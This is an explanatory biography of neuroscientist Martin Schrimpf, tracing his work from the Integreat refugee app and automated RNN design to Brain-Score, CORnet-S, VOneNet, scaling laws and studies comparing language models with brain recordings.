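# Martin Schrimpf: from machine learning and MIT's DiCarlo lab to the EPFL NeuroAI laboratory

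## Studies, start-ups and early machine learning work

Martin Schrimpf is a computer scientist and neuroscientist who builds artificial neural networks as models of the brain and measures how closely they match it. He has been a tenure-track assistant professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, since June 2023, according to EPFL's *Meet Martin Schrimpf!* (2023), and leads the NeuroAI laboratory there. NeuroAI research uses artificial neural networks to explain brains, and findings about brains to study or build such networks. Schrimpf came to the field from software. Most of the dates below come from his EPFL staff profile, *Martin Schrimpf*.

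| Years | Where | What |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–2014 | Technical University of Munich (TUM) | Bachelor's degree in information systems |
| 2014–2017 | TUM, LMU Munich and the University of Augsburg | Master's degree in software engineering |
| 2015 | Augsburg | Launch of Integreat, an app for refugees |
| 2016–2017 | Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory, Harvard Medical School | Master's thesis on object recognition |
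| 2017 | Salesforce Research | Paper on automated network design, from an internship |
| 2017–2022 | MIT | Doctorate with James DiCarlo |
| Since June 2023 | EPFL | NeuroAI laboratory |

He also founded and exited a start-up that digitised documents, worked on digital navigation at Promonde in Dubai, and worked on language processing at MetaMind, a deep-learning company now part of Salesforce. Schmidt Sciences, the funder of one of his fellowships, also mentions work at Oracle in its profile *Martin Schrimpf*.

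### Integreat and the way out of industry

Integreat grew out of a brochure for refugees printed by the Augsburg association Tür an Tür. Its addresses kept going out of date, and Daniel Kehne, a student who volunteered at the association, took the idea of a digital version to TUM, where students and staff built the app within eight months, according to TUM's *Integreat*. Schrimpf was one of about a dozen student developers. The launch notice, Integreat (2015), credits Kehne with making the project possible and quotes both him and Schrimpf at the presentation in Augsburg on 26 November 2015. Cities upload their own content in several languages, and refugees need an internet connection only once, to download it, as Schrimpf explained in TUM's *Instant help for the people* (2015).

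On 4 May 2018 the Integreat team learned that it was a finalist in the Google.org Impact Challenge. Every finalist received money, and Integreat was to get at least €250,000, more than twice its yearly turnover, according to its *Independence, Volunteering and Impact* (2018). EPFL's profile of Schrimpf, which calls him a finalist, and Schmidt Sciences' profile, which lists a Google.org Impact Challenge prize, are therefore both right. By August 2019, 52 German cities and municipalities used the app, according to TUM's *Information Platform for Refugees (Integreat)*. EPFL now says it reaches a sixth of the cities in Germany.

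"I kind of stumbled into science; it was never the plan," Schrimpf said in the EPFL interview *We're building an in-silico replica of the brain*. At each stage he expected to leave university for a company. His start-up work changed his mind, because he concluded that other people could do it and that he was having less impact than he wanted. He also wanted machines to learn on their own, rather than having to write every program himself. So he wrote to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT and got a project with Kreiman. There he noticed that many people were going into machine learning but very few were using large models to understand the brain, and he thought one more person would make a difference in that work.

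That account dates from years later, but an interview TUM did with him about Integreat in December 2015 supports it. He was 23, had already planned the Harvard visit, and said the question that really interested him was "What is intelligence?"

### Some terms, and two meanings of "alignment"

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the strengths of the connections, called weights, then adds up the results and passes on a single number. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. The network processes examples in batches, and after each batch the algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

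A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity measures how badly it does so. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 60 equally likely words. Lower is better.

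"Alignment" means different things in two fields. In AI safety, an aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend. Schrimpf uses the word for a match with brains and people, so a model can have high brain alignment and still be unsafe or share none of our values. His EPFL profile lists "human alignment" among his areas of expertise, and he says on his website that he aims for networks whose internal representations match the brain's and whose outputs match human behaviour. When he described models of vision and language as "starting to be aligned" in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025), he meant that their scores were approaching the best that the brain data allow.

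### Hidden objects and damaged networks

The vision models of 2016 were feed-forward, meaning that information passed once through a stack of layers, from pixels to a label, with no loops. The visual cortex has many loops, and Schrimpf joined a project on whether they help people recognise partly hidden objects. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) reported the results, and Schrimpf was one of its three equal first authors.

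Volunteers sorted pictures of 325 objects into five categories, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of an object was visible, and 59% when about 10% was visible. When the team showed a noise pattern within a tenth of a second after the picture, recognition of partial objects fell sharply. Such a mask is thought to interrupt the slower, looping part of visual processing while sparing the first pass. Recordings from electrodes in epilepsy patients gave weak support for this explanation, as pictures that took longer to produce a response also tended to be disrupted more by the mask (a correlation of 0.37, from two electrodes).

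The computational half used AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained to label photographs. It matched human accuracy on whole objects but fell below it when less than 40% of an object was visible. The team then connected the units of its top feature layer to one another as a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and moves step by step from any nearby state towards a stored one. The stored patterns were AlexNet's responses to the whole objects. The network's response to a partial chair was at first similar to its responses to other fragments, but ended up grouped with its responses to chairs. Accuracy rose to 57%, but fell to 37% when a mask was fed in after two steps.

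This makes loops a plausible explanation, which is all that Tang and colleagues claimed. They pointed out that a loop with a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a deeper feed-forward network, so AlexNet's failure does not rule out every feed-forward design. The model's memory also held whole versions of the objects it had to complete, which helped it.

Schrimpf's master's thesis, *Brain-inspired Recurrent Neural Algorithms for Advanced Object Recognition* (2017), covered the same experiments and added a second set, in which recurrent connections carried information about the surrounding scene. In the introduction, he noted that engineers had long since stopped taking their designs from the brain and followed mathematical optimisation instead, yet the resulting networks predicted the activity of neurons rather well. This observation mattered more for what he did next than the experiments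 did.

A second paper from Kreiman's group examined robustness to changes inside the network. Brains constantly lose neurons and rewire connections but still recognize familiar objects. *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks to Internal Architecture and Weight Perturbations* (Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, 2017) tested how well a trained AlexNet classifies images after damage to its weights. The researchers set a random share of one layer's incoming weights to zero and tested the network again without retraining it. The intact network had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images, compared with 0.5% by chance.

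The effect of removing weights from AlexNet depended almost entirely on the layer. The network lost less than 30% of its performance when over 70% of the weights in one of the upper layers were removed, but fell almost to chance when the first layer lost the same share. With half the weights removed, performance was at least 70.8% for any of the top three convolutional layers (the layers that detect image features), 60.7% for the second and 26.9% for the first.

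Cheney and colleagues explained this by redundancy. A unit high in the network draws on many overlapping features from below and can work without some of them, while the first layer receives only raw pixels. Consistent with this, deleting whole units nearly always did more harm than deleting the same share of weights at random, as one would expect if a unit's inputs are more redundant than the units themselves. However, training had prepared the last layers before the output for such damage by randomly switching off units. The first layer is also tiny, with about 35,000 weights against some 885,000 in the third, so removing 70% leaves far fewer weights there.

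### Designing recurrent networks by machine

As an intern at Salesforce Research, Schrimpf worked on having a computer invent a network, whereas both Kreiman projects had changed an existing one. He shared first authorship equally with Stephen Merity, and James Bradbury and Richard Socher were co-authors. They studied recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory from one step to the next. At step $t$, an RNN combines the current input $x_t$ with its previous output $h_{t-1}$ to produce a new output $h_t$, using a formula called the cell. The dominant cell at the time was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps an extra long-term memory $c_t$ and controls it with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much to keep. People had arrived at such formulas by intuition and a lot of trial and error.

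Schrimpf, Merity and colleagues (2017), in *A Flexible Approach to Automated RNN Architecture Generation*, first needed a way to write down any cell so that a computer could manipulate it. They defined a small language of operators. MM multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, Add and Mult combine two inputs, and Tanh, Sigmoid and ReLU apply fixed curves. The simplest RNN comes out as tanh(Add(MM(x), MM(h))). Read it from the inside: multiply the current input by one set of weights, multiply the previous output by another, add the two, and squash the sum to between −1 and 1. In ordinary notation,

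$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

A seventh operator, Gate3, blends two inputs in proportions set by a third:

$$\text{Gate3}(x, y, f) = \sigma(f)\circ x + (1-\sigma(f))\circ y,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid curve and $\circ$ multiplies element by element. An extended version of the language added things that hardly anyone put in an RNN, such as division, sines and cosines.

A generator then builds new formulas. It starts at the output, picks an operator, and fills that operator's empty slots from left to right until every branch ends in an input. It can pick operators at random, or it can be a network trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses each operator based on the half-built formula and receives a reward based on how well the finished cell performs.

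Training every candidate would take too long, so a ranking network predicts how well each one will perform. Its structure mirrors the candidate's formula, with one learned function for each operator. In the language-modelling experiment, the generator produced up to 50,000 random formulas per round, and at most 32 of them were fully trained: the 28 with the best predictions and four chosen by weighted random sampling.

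Finally, the evaluator turns each chosen formula into code, trains the network on the real task and records the score. The scores become new training data for the ranking network or the generator, and the next round begins. Cells that diverged during training also serve as examples of what to avoid.

The team lacked the computing power to run all of this together. They used random generation with the ranking network for language modelling, and reinforcement learning without the ranking network for translation, so the results do not show which kind of generator is better.

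The best cell from the language search was BC3, which takes its name from the start of an identifying code. Few people would have drawn it. In an LSTM the old memory passes into the new one more or less directly, through a gate. In BC3 it first goes through two matrix multiplications and two products with the current input, and then through a gate and a tanh. Schrimpf and colleagues admitted that it was not obvious why such a thing should train stably at all. They compared it with other cells on two standard collections of text:

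| Cell | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | WikiText-2, test perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| BC3 | 61.4 | 76.4 |
| NASCell (54 million weights) | 62.4 | – |
| GRU, a simpler gated cell | 74.0 | 89.1 |

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had found NASCell through an earlier automated search optimised for Penn Treebank. BC3 beat it by one point on that text with fewer than half the weights (24 million), but BC3 used the newer training recipe that had brought the LSTM to 57.3, while NASCell's score came from an older one. The GRU's score shows that the newer recipe alone does not guarantee a good result, but it could easily account for a one-point gap. BC3 clearly lost to the LSTM on both texts, and by more than ten points on WikiText-2, the text used in the search that produced BC3. However, most of the training settings had been chosen with the LSTM in mind.

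For English-to-German translation, the generated cells replaced the part of the system that reads the source sentence. The search used a small dataset of 30,000 photo captions. Of 3,450 designs, 806 beat the LSTM on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The best design scored 36.53, compared with 34.05 for the LSTM. The generator used familiar operators early on and exotic ones later, once its cells had become stable. In several designs, the search rediscovered known techniques, such as adding a layer's input back to its output.

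The team then trained the top five cells on a larger dataset of about 210,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. All five scored below the LSTM, with the best reaching 23.04 against the LSTM's 24.39. BC3, which came from a different task, beat all five with 23.32. The default settings probably favoured the LSTM, and nobody retuned them. Even so, the most likely explanation is the one Schrimpf and colleagues gave, that the search had found cells that suited photo captions and that a search for generally good cells would have to use more data or several datasets at once.

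Salesforce's blog post on the work, *A Domain Specific Language for Automated RNN Architecture Search* (2017), suggested that people may be limiting themselves by trusting intuition over large-scale experiment. The results only partly support this, because strange cells can work, but the cell that people had designed and tuned still performed better in the harder comparisons. Schrimpf kept the attitude anyway. In the EPFL interview he called his philosophy of research "hardcore empiricism", meaning building models that work even if they look complicated.

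This search soon became outdated as a way of designing networks. The method in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing* (2018) reached a perplexity of 56.3 on Penn Treebank with a thousandth of the computation of standard architecture search. Transformers, which relate all the words of a passage to one another instead of processing them in order, then replaced recurrent networks in language modelling. Automated AI research has since come to mean agents that attempt whole projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) called progress "exceptionally fast", but they found that two frontier models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training method that people had invented and the models had never seen.

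## The doctorate with James DiCarlo: scoring vision models against the brain

James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT, where Schrimpf took his doctorate, studies how primates recognise objects at a glance. Much of this happens in the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas (V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, or IT) in which neurons respond to more complex features from one area to the next. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, DiCarlo and others reported that networks trained only to label photographs had developed internal activity much like that of neurons in V4 and IT. Yamins and DiCarlo suggested that networks that did the task better would also match the brain better. By 2018 the best networks' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, had risen from 58% to over 80%, but it was unclear whether they had also become more like brains.

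The data that could settle this were held in separate laboratories. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) explained that anyone with a new model had to work out which measurements mattered, obtain them, and compare the model fairly with everyone else's, which is difficult without knowing each experiment in detail. Most people understandably chose a narrower problem. The field therefore had models of edge detection, texture and faces, but few that covered the whole process from image to decision.

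Schrimpf started Brain-Score in 2017 to put the datasets and models in one place. *Brain-Score*, a paper with Schrimpf and Jonas Kubilius as equal first authors, presented the first version in September 2018. Schrimpf designed the platform with DiCarlo and Jonathan Prescott-Roy, wrote the code for the metrics and benchmarks with four others, and ran the model comparisons with Kubilius. Colleagues had recorded the neurons and developed the metrics.

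### How a model gets its score

The central measure is neural predictivity: how well a model's activity, passed through a fitted linear map, predicts brain responses to images that the fit did not use. For V4 and IT it works like this:

1. Two macaques look at 2,560 grey images, each showing an object such as a car or a face pasted onto an unrelated background. Each image appears for a tenth of a second, about 50 times in all. Electrodes record from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and the researchers average each site's firing between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears.
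2. The model receives the same images. The software records the activity of one layer and condenses it to 1,000 numbers per image.
3. For each recording site, the software fits a linear map on 90% of the images, $y = Xw + \varepsilon$, where $y$ is the site's responses, $X$ the model's activity, $w$ the fitted weights and $\varepsilon$ the noise.
4. The map predicts the site's responses to the remaining 10%, and the software correlates the predictions with the real responses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This happens ten times, with a different tenth of the images held out each time.
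5. The score for a region is the median over its recording sites, averaged over the ten rounds.
6. The software repeats all this for other layers and keeps the best layer for each region.

A neuron never responds exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not score 1. To estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, the researchers split the repeated presentations of each image in half and correlated the neural responses to one half with the responses to the other. The ceiling was 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT. The 2018 paper lists the neural scores beside the ceiling and does not divide them by it.

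The third benchmark covers behaviour. On a website, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. A model scores well if it finds the same images hard as people do, so a network that never made a mistake would not get full marks. Here the formula does correct for noise:

$$r = \frac{r_{st}}{\sqrt{r_{ss}\,r_{tt}}}$$

The raw correlation between the model and people is $r_{st}$. The model's correlation with itself on repeated trials is $r_{ss}$, and people's correlation with themselves is $r_{tt}$.

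In an example with invented numbers, a network predicts five IT sites with correlations of 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.70. Its IT score is the median, 0.58, assuming all ten rounds give the same result. It scores 0.64 on V4. Its raw behavioural correlation with people is 0.30, the consistency of people's own answers is 0.64, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image, so $r_{ss} = 1$. Its behavioural score is therefore $0.30/\sqrt{0.64} = 0.375$. The Brain-Score is the average of the three scores, $(0.64 + 0.58 + 0.375)/3 \approx 0.53$, which would have put this network in the middle of the 2018 table.

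A perfect model would score 1 after the behavioural correction, but in the paper Schrimpf and colleagues compare the behavioural results with a ceiling of 0.497, so it is unclear whether the published figures include the correction.

### The first ranking

| Benchmark | Best model | Score | Noise ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4 | VGG-19 | 0.672 | 0.892 |
| IT | DenseNet-169 | 0.606 | 0.817 |
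| Behaviour | ResNet-101 | 0.389 | 0.497 |

All three winners were ordinary image classifiers from computer vision, and DenseNet-169 had the best average, 0.549. Among networks with less than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy correlated strongly with Brain-Score (0.92), but above 70% there was no significant correlation. PNASNet, the most accurate network in the comparison at 82.9%, came 13th, although the gap was small, since the top 21 models all scored between 0.521 and 0.549. The link suggested in 2014 no longer held for the most accurate networks, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that further progress would need guidance from neuroscience.

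Scores on a benchmark made from two monkeys and one style of image could easily fail to generalize to other monkeys or images. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* by scoring the models on new data. The models' original IT scores correlated at 0.87 with their scores on new monkeys that saw the same kind of image, but at only 0.57 when the new monkeys saw ordinary photographs. The ranking of models therefore carries over to new data, but depends a good deal on the type of image.

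The remedy was to add data. Brain-Score had six benchmarks in 2020, with 23 more on the way. Schrimpf spoke of over fifty datasets in his EPFL interview, and Quanta Magazine reported nearly a hundred in June 2025. Many of the recordings come from macaques, although Quanta described them as human. In 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues weighted every benchmark equally because they thought any other weighting would be arbitrary. They also proposed limiting how often people could submit models, to stop them from tuning a network to the test. Schrimpf later scored language models against brain data in the same way.

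### Three models that came out of it

DenseNet-169 has 169 layers and the ventral stream has four main areas, so it is hard to say which layer corresponds to which area. Kubilius and Schrimpf, again sharing first authorship, and their colleagues started from the anatomy instead. They tried hundreds of designs before settling on CORnet-S, which has four blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. The V1 block passes information straight through. The others feed their output back in as new input, so the V2 and IT blocks run twice on each image and the V4 block runs four times. Schrimpf had studied such loops with Kreiman, and CORnet-S put them in a network that could label real photographs. It is only 15 layers deep and reached 73.1% on ImageNet.

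CORnet-S also took first place on Brain-Score, with 0.471. By then the benchmark had a fourth part, which measured timing. Some images take longer than others to become recognisable in the activity of IT, and the new test checked whether a model was slow on the same images as the monkeys. CORnet-S got 0.25. Feed-forward networks give a single response with no timing, so they got 0. The timing score accounts for CORnet-S's whole lead. Going by the 2018 table, DenseNet-169 was slightly ahead on the three older measures, by 0.549 to 0.544, and a zero for timing lowers its average to about 0.41. It is fair to count timing, since brains take time to respond, but CORnet-S was no better than DenseNet-169 at predicting how strongly neurons respond.

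The case for loops rests more on another experiment in the same paper, in which Kubilius and colleagues changed parts of the CORnet-S circuit one at a time and left timing out of the score. A few steps of recurrence mattered more than anything else they varied. However, they used the same training settings for every variant and could not rule out that retuning those settings would shrink the differences.

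The 2020 VOneNet project, led by Joel Dapello and Tiago Marques, tested whether a more brain-like network would also be a better one. Schrimpf was the third of six authors. Someone who knows an image classifier's weights can make it mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The project's paper, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first showed that among 30 networks, those that better predicted neurons in V1 also held up better against such attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

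They then replaced the first stage of several networks with a simulated V1. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, with values drawn from measurements of real V1 neurons, and training does not change them. Two kinds of simulated cell process the filters' output, and random noise that grows with the response imitates the unreliability of real neurons. The rest of the network trains as usual. On a mixture of attacks and everyday damage such as blur, the new networks beat the originals by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the team changed the V1 stage and saw robustness improve. The noise provided much of the protection against attacks but could not explain the gain on its own.

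The third project measured how much training a model needs to match the brain. A network like CORnet-S needs millions of weight changes, each based on a labelled image, and no young animal gets that kind of teaching. The paper, *Wiring Up Vision*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, with Franziska Geiger as first author and Schrimpf as second. Starting from CORnet-S, they and their colleagues found that 2% of the usual updates gave about 80% of the fully trained model's match to the brain. Better random starting weights gave 54% with no training, and training only about 5% of the connections gave nearly 80%. Combining all three methods kept about 80% of the match with about a hundredth of the usual updates.

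Geiger and colleagues wanted to know how much of the visual system could be in place at birth. Their figures are also a reason to be cautious about the metric, because if an untrained network gets more than half of the score, much of any model's score comes from its architecture and the linear fit and has little to do with what it has learned about objects.

### More computing power

Networks have grown enormously since 2018, and AI has improved largely because of it. At EPFL, Schrimpf and his student Abdulkadir Gokce tested whether size helps with brains too. Earlier comparisons had used finished networks that differed in a dozen ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, which appeared at the conference ICML in 2025, trained over 600 networks themselves. They varied the design, the number of weights and the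 number of training images, from one per category up to the whole of ImageNet or of EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million images chosen to resemble what people see in daily life. They scored every network on V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, this time as a share of the best possible score, and fitted curves to the results:

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16}$$

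Here $\tilde{C}$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. As it grows, the behavioural score approaches 1, a perfect match, while the neural score levels off at 0.48.

According to the formula for the behavioural curve, halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. They also calculated that extra computation is best divided, on a logarithmic scale, about 30% to model size and 70% to data. With ten times the computation, that means a network twice as large, trained on five times as many images.

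Scale improved the match to behaviour most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Networks trained without labels and networks with quite different designs reached the same kind of plateau. CORnet-S did well with few training images, but its advantage faded as the data grew, so recurrence looks more like a way to learn from less data than a permanent improvement in the match.

The data might partly explain the plateau. The V4 and IT scores were still based on the 2,560 images described above. Schrimpf and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that their neural ceiling is too high, because it measures how consistently a neuron responds, and no general model can be expected to predict the quirks of one particular monkey. With only two animals, they could not estimate a lower ceiling. Some of the missing half may therefore be impossible for any model to predict. Still, these networks kept getting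 better at labelling images and matching human mistakes without getting better at predicting the neurons, so better AI no longer gives better predictions of neural responses. Gokce and Schrimpf suggest building in more biology, as VOneNet did, or training directly on brain recordings.

### Prediction and explanation

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, objects to scoring vision models against the brain. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), he, Malhotra and colleagues argue that a high score is poor evidence that a network sees as we do. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in completely different ways. They say researchers who want to find out how something works should change one thing at a time and see what happens, as psychologists have done with vision for over a century.

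They had an experiment as well as the clock example. Their group trained networks on pictures containing a small patch of pixels that revealed the category, so the networks could classify the pictures without using the object. These networks predicted activity in macaque IT much better when the test images contained the patches than when they did not. The result was unpublished at the time. Something similar could happen with natural images, where a cat's shape and fur appear together. People rely mainly on shape and many networks rely on texture, so a network that recognises fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

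Brain-Score would not detect this because it averages across experimental conditions. One of its datasets came from experiments that compared photographs with line drawings, among other things, to separate shape from texture, but averaging removed that comparison. Bowers and colleagues also complained that the IT scores came from only three monkeys, and that the two V1 benchmarks correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first and 0.245 on the second. More recordings would help with those problems, but not with the clock.

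DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Let's move forward* (2023), on which Schrimpf was the last of seven authors. They agreed that current networks are imperfect models of vision, but said that Bowers had offered nothing better. They want models that accept any image, because a model made for one illusion makes no predictions for almost all the images a person could see. They also argued that any behavioural experiment can become a benchmark, and had begun converting the ones Bowers listed. On the first, a test of how people perceive shape, some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two of the other studies had no human data to compare with, and three used measures such as reaction times, for which the models had no standard output.

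This is a good answer to the complaint that benchmarks ignore psychology, but a weaker one to the clock example. A converted experiment can distinguish the two kinds of model only if the benchmark scores the difference between conditions, and Brain-Score had been averaging out that difference. Bowers and colleagues responded that they did not want to abandon neural networks, but that models should explain findings, and that a model could be useful without taking images as input.

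Schrimpf's "hardcore empiricism" puts him on the other side. In 2020 he and his colleagues wrote that it is not obvious that a model of something as complicated as the brain should be simple. They argued that nobody can know whether the field's existing ideas are enough until someone combines them in a working model and tests it on everything. Theory can come later, as Newton's laws came decades after Kepler's laws of planetary motion. That comparison is somewhat generous to neural networks, since Kepler's laws fit on a few lines and a network has millions of weights. But Schrimpf and his colleagues also argued that an accurate model is useful before anyone understands it, for example to work out how to stimulate the visual cortex of a blind person. Schrimpf does not insist that everyone work this way, and told Quanta in June 2025 that the different approaches are different bets.

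## Language models and the brain: the work with Evelina Fedorenko and Joshua Tenenbaum

Schrimpf's method for scoring vision models can also be used outside vision, and he applied it to language while he was still a student in DiCarlo's laboratory.

People process language mainly in the language network, a set of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left side of the brain. These regions respond much more to written or spoken language than to anything else, and damage to them impairs language. Their exact position differs from person to person, so researchers find them with a test called a localizer. In a scanner, the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words such as "blork", and the regions that respond more to the sentences count as the language network. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, developed this test with colleagues.

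Cognitive scientists had long doubted that neural networks could model language, because the networks lack explicit symbols. Earlier models had explained at most 30 to 50% of the predictable part of the brain signal. Researchers had usually tested only a few models on a single dataset, which made it hard to tell what the good models had in common.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) provided the large comparison of language models with the brain that had been missing. Schrimpf was first author and supplied the analysis tools. He carried out the research with Idan Blank, Greta Tuckute and Carina Kauf, who contributed equally, and Eghbal Hosseini helped to analyse the data. Nancy Kanwisher, another MIT neuroscientist, helped to design the study. Fedorenko and Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of the mind at MIT, were joint senior authors.

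### Forty-three models

The simplest of the 43 models were word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers whatever the context. Others were recurrent networks, and most were transformers, including several versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The team gave each model the text that people had read or heard, then scored it much as Brain-Score had scored vision models in 2018. This time, they divided each correlation by a noise ceiling, estimated from how well other people's recordings predict one person's.

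| Data | People | Material | Ceiling (correlation) | Best-known model, GPT2-xl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read three times | 0.32 | Close to 100% of the ceiling |
| Electrodes on the brain surface | 5 | 52 sentences, read word by word | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | Stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32% |
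| Reading times | 179 | Ten stories, read word by word | 0.76 | Close to the ceiling |

GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, predicted the brain data best overall. Even a score near 100% left most of the variation in the recordings unexplained, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of it. The ceiling for the monkey IT neurons was far higher. On the stories, GPT2-xl fell well short of even a low ceiling, perhaps because stories require readers to track much more context.

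Models that did well on one set of recordings tended to do well on the others. Their scores on the passages correlated with their scores on the other two sets at 0.50 and 0.63. To find what the good models shared, the team measured how well each model predicted the next word in WikiText-2, the text on which Schrimpf had tested his BC3 cell in 2017. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain recordings better (a correlation of 0.44), although the link was not significant for the electrode data alone. They also tended to match reading times better (0.67). Scores on GLUE, a collection of tests such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with the match to the brain.

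Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence for the old hypothesis that the brain's language system is optimised to predict what comes next as a way to extract meaning.

They also tested all 43 models before training, with random weights. Untrained GPT2-xl still scored about 51% on average across the three sets of brain recordings, whereas giving each word a list of random numbers, as long as the one GPT2-xl uses, scored below 15%. Training raised the models' scores by 53% on average. The team suggested that the architecture contributes a good deal to the match, much as evolution may give the cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

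### From correlation to prediction

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, also found a correlation with next-word prediction, and theirs was stronger, at 0.85. They used fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts, and compared 97 representations, meaning sets of internal activity taken from language models, translation systems and other language software.

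Antonello and Huth disagreed with the 2021 paper about what this correlation means. To predict the next word, a model has to pick up grammar, topic, who a pronoun refers to and much else, and these features are useful for almost any task involving language. So they measured how well each representation could be turned into the other 96. This general usefulness correlated with the match to the brain at 0.86, as strongly as next-word prediction did. They also measured how well each representation predicted the internal activity of a program that translates English into German, which correlated with the match to the brain at 0.78. The 2021 paper's reasoning would then imply that the brain listens to English in order to translate it into German, but none of the five listeners spoke German fluently.

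Their other argument concerns the layers within GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the match to the brain peaks 60 to 80% of the way through the model and then drops sharply. In the twelve-layer version, the last layer explained nothing in the brain recordings that the ninth did not already explain. If part of the cortex represented predictions of the next word, the last layer should add something there.

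The German example is convincing. It shows that even if models that predict well match the brain, it doesn't follow that the brain is built to predict. The layer argument is weaker against what Schrimpf and colleagues proposed, because a system can develop through prediction without storing its next guess in a form that fMRI can detect. Antonello and Huth concede this, but object that the theory then becomes too vague to test. Schrimpf's side can also point to GLUE, where general usefulness might be expected to show up too. But GLUE covers only a handful of narrow judgements, and the 2021 team tested models on them only through a simple linear readout.

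Antonello and Huth stress that none of this is evidence against prediction in the brain, and there is more direct evidence for it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in nine people listening to a podcast and found signs of next-word prediction before the word began. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings of 304 listeners to argue that the brain predicts over several timescales. Antonello and Huth reply that even in these studies, information about the coming word may be a by-product of some other process, because words in a sentence carry information about one another.

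Another way to find out what the match consists of is to alter the model's text and measure how the score changes. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, with Fedorenko as senior author, did this in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024). They used the fMRI recordings from the 2021 study, made while people read short passages, and gave GPT2-xl altered versions of the same sentences.

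| What GPT2-xl received | Correlation with the brain data |
| --- | --- |
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| The same words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Only function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |
| A random sentence from the dataset | 0.01 |

Reversing a sentence breaks its grammar but lowers the score by only about a quarter, while removing the content words eliminates nearly all of it. The match between GPT2-xl and these recordings therefore depends mostly on which things a sentence is about. This could be because the language network responds more to meaning than to form, or because fMRI averages over seconds and hundreds of thousands of neurons, which blurs the effects of form. Prediction may also play a part, since the changes that lowered the score also made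 the sentences harder for the model to predict. The original sentences scored above the ceiling of 0.32, so the ceiling in the 2021 study was probably too low.

### Training on a child's share of words

Critics often object that language models train on far too much text to be good models of people. A child hears about 100 million words in ten years, and many models train on thousands of times more. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. Schrimpf helped with methods and software.

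The copy trained on 100 million words predicted the fMRI responses to short passages about as well as the fully trained GPT-2, and the billion-word copy did no better. A second experiment followed one model through training on 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its match to the brain responses stopped improving after about a tenth of the first pass through the text.

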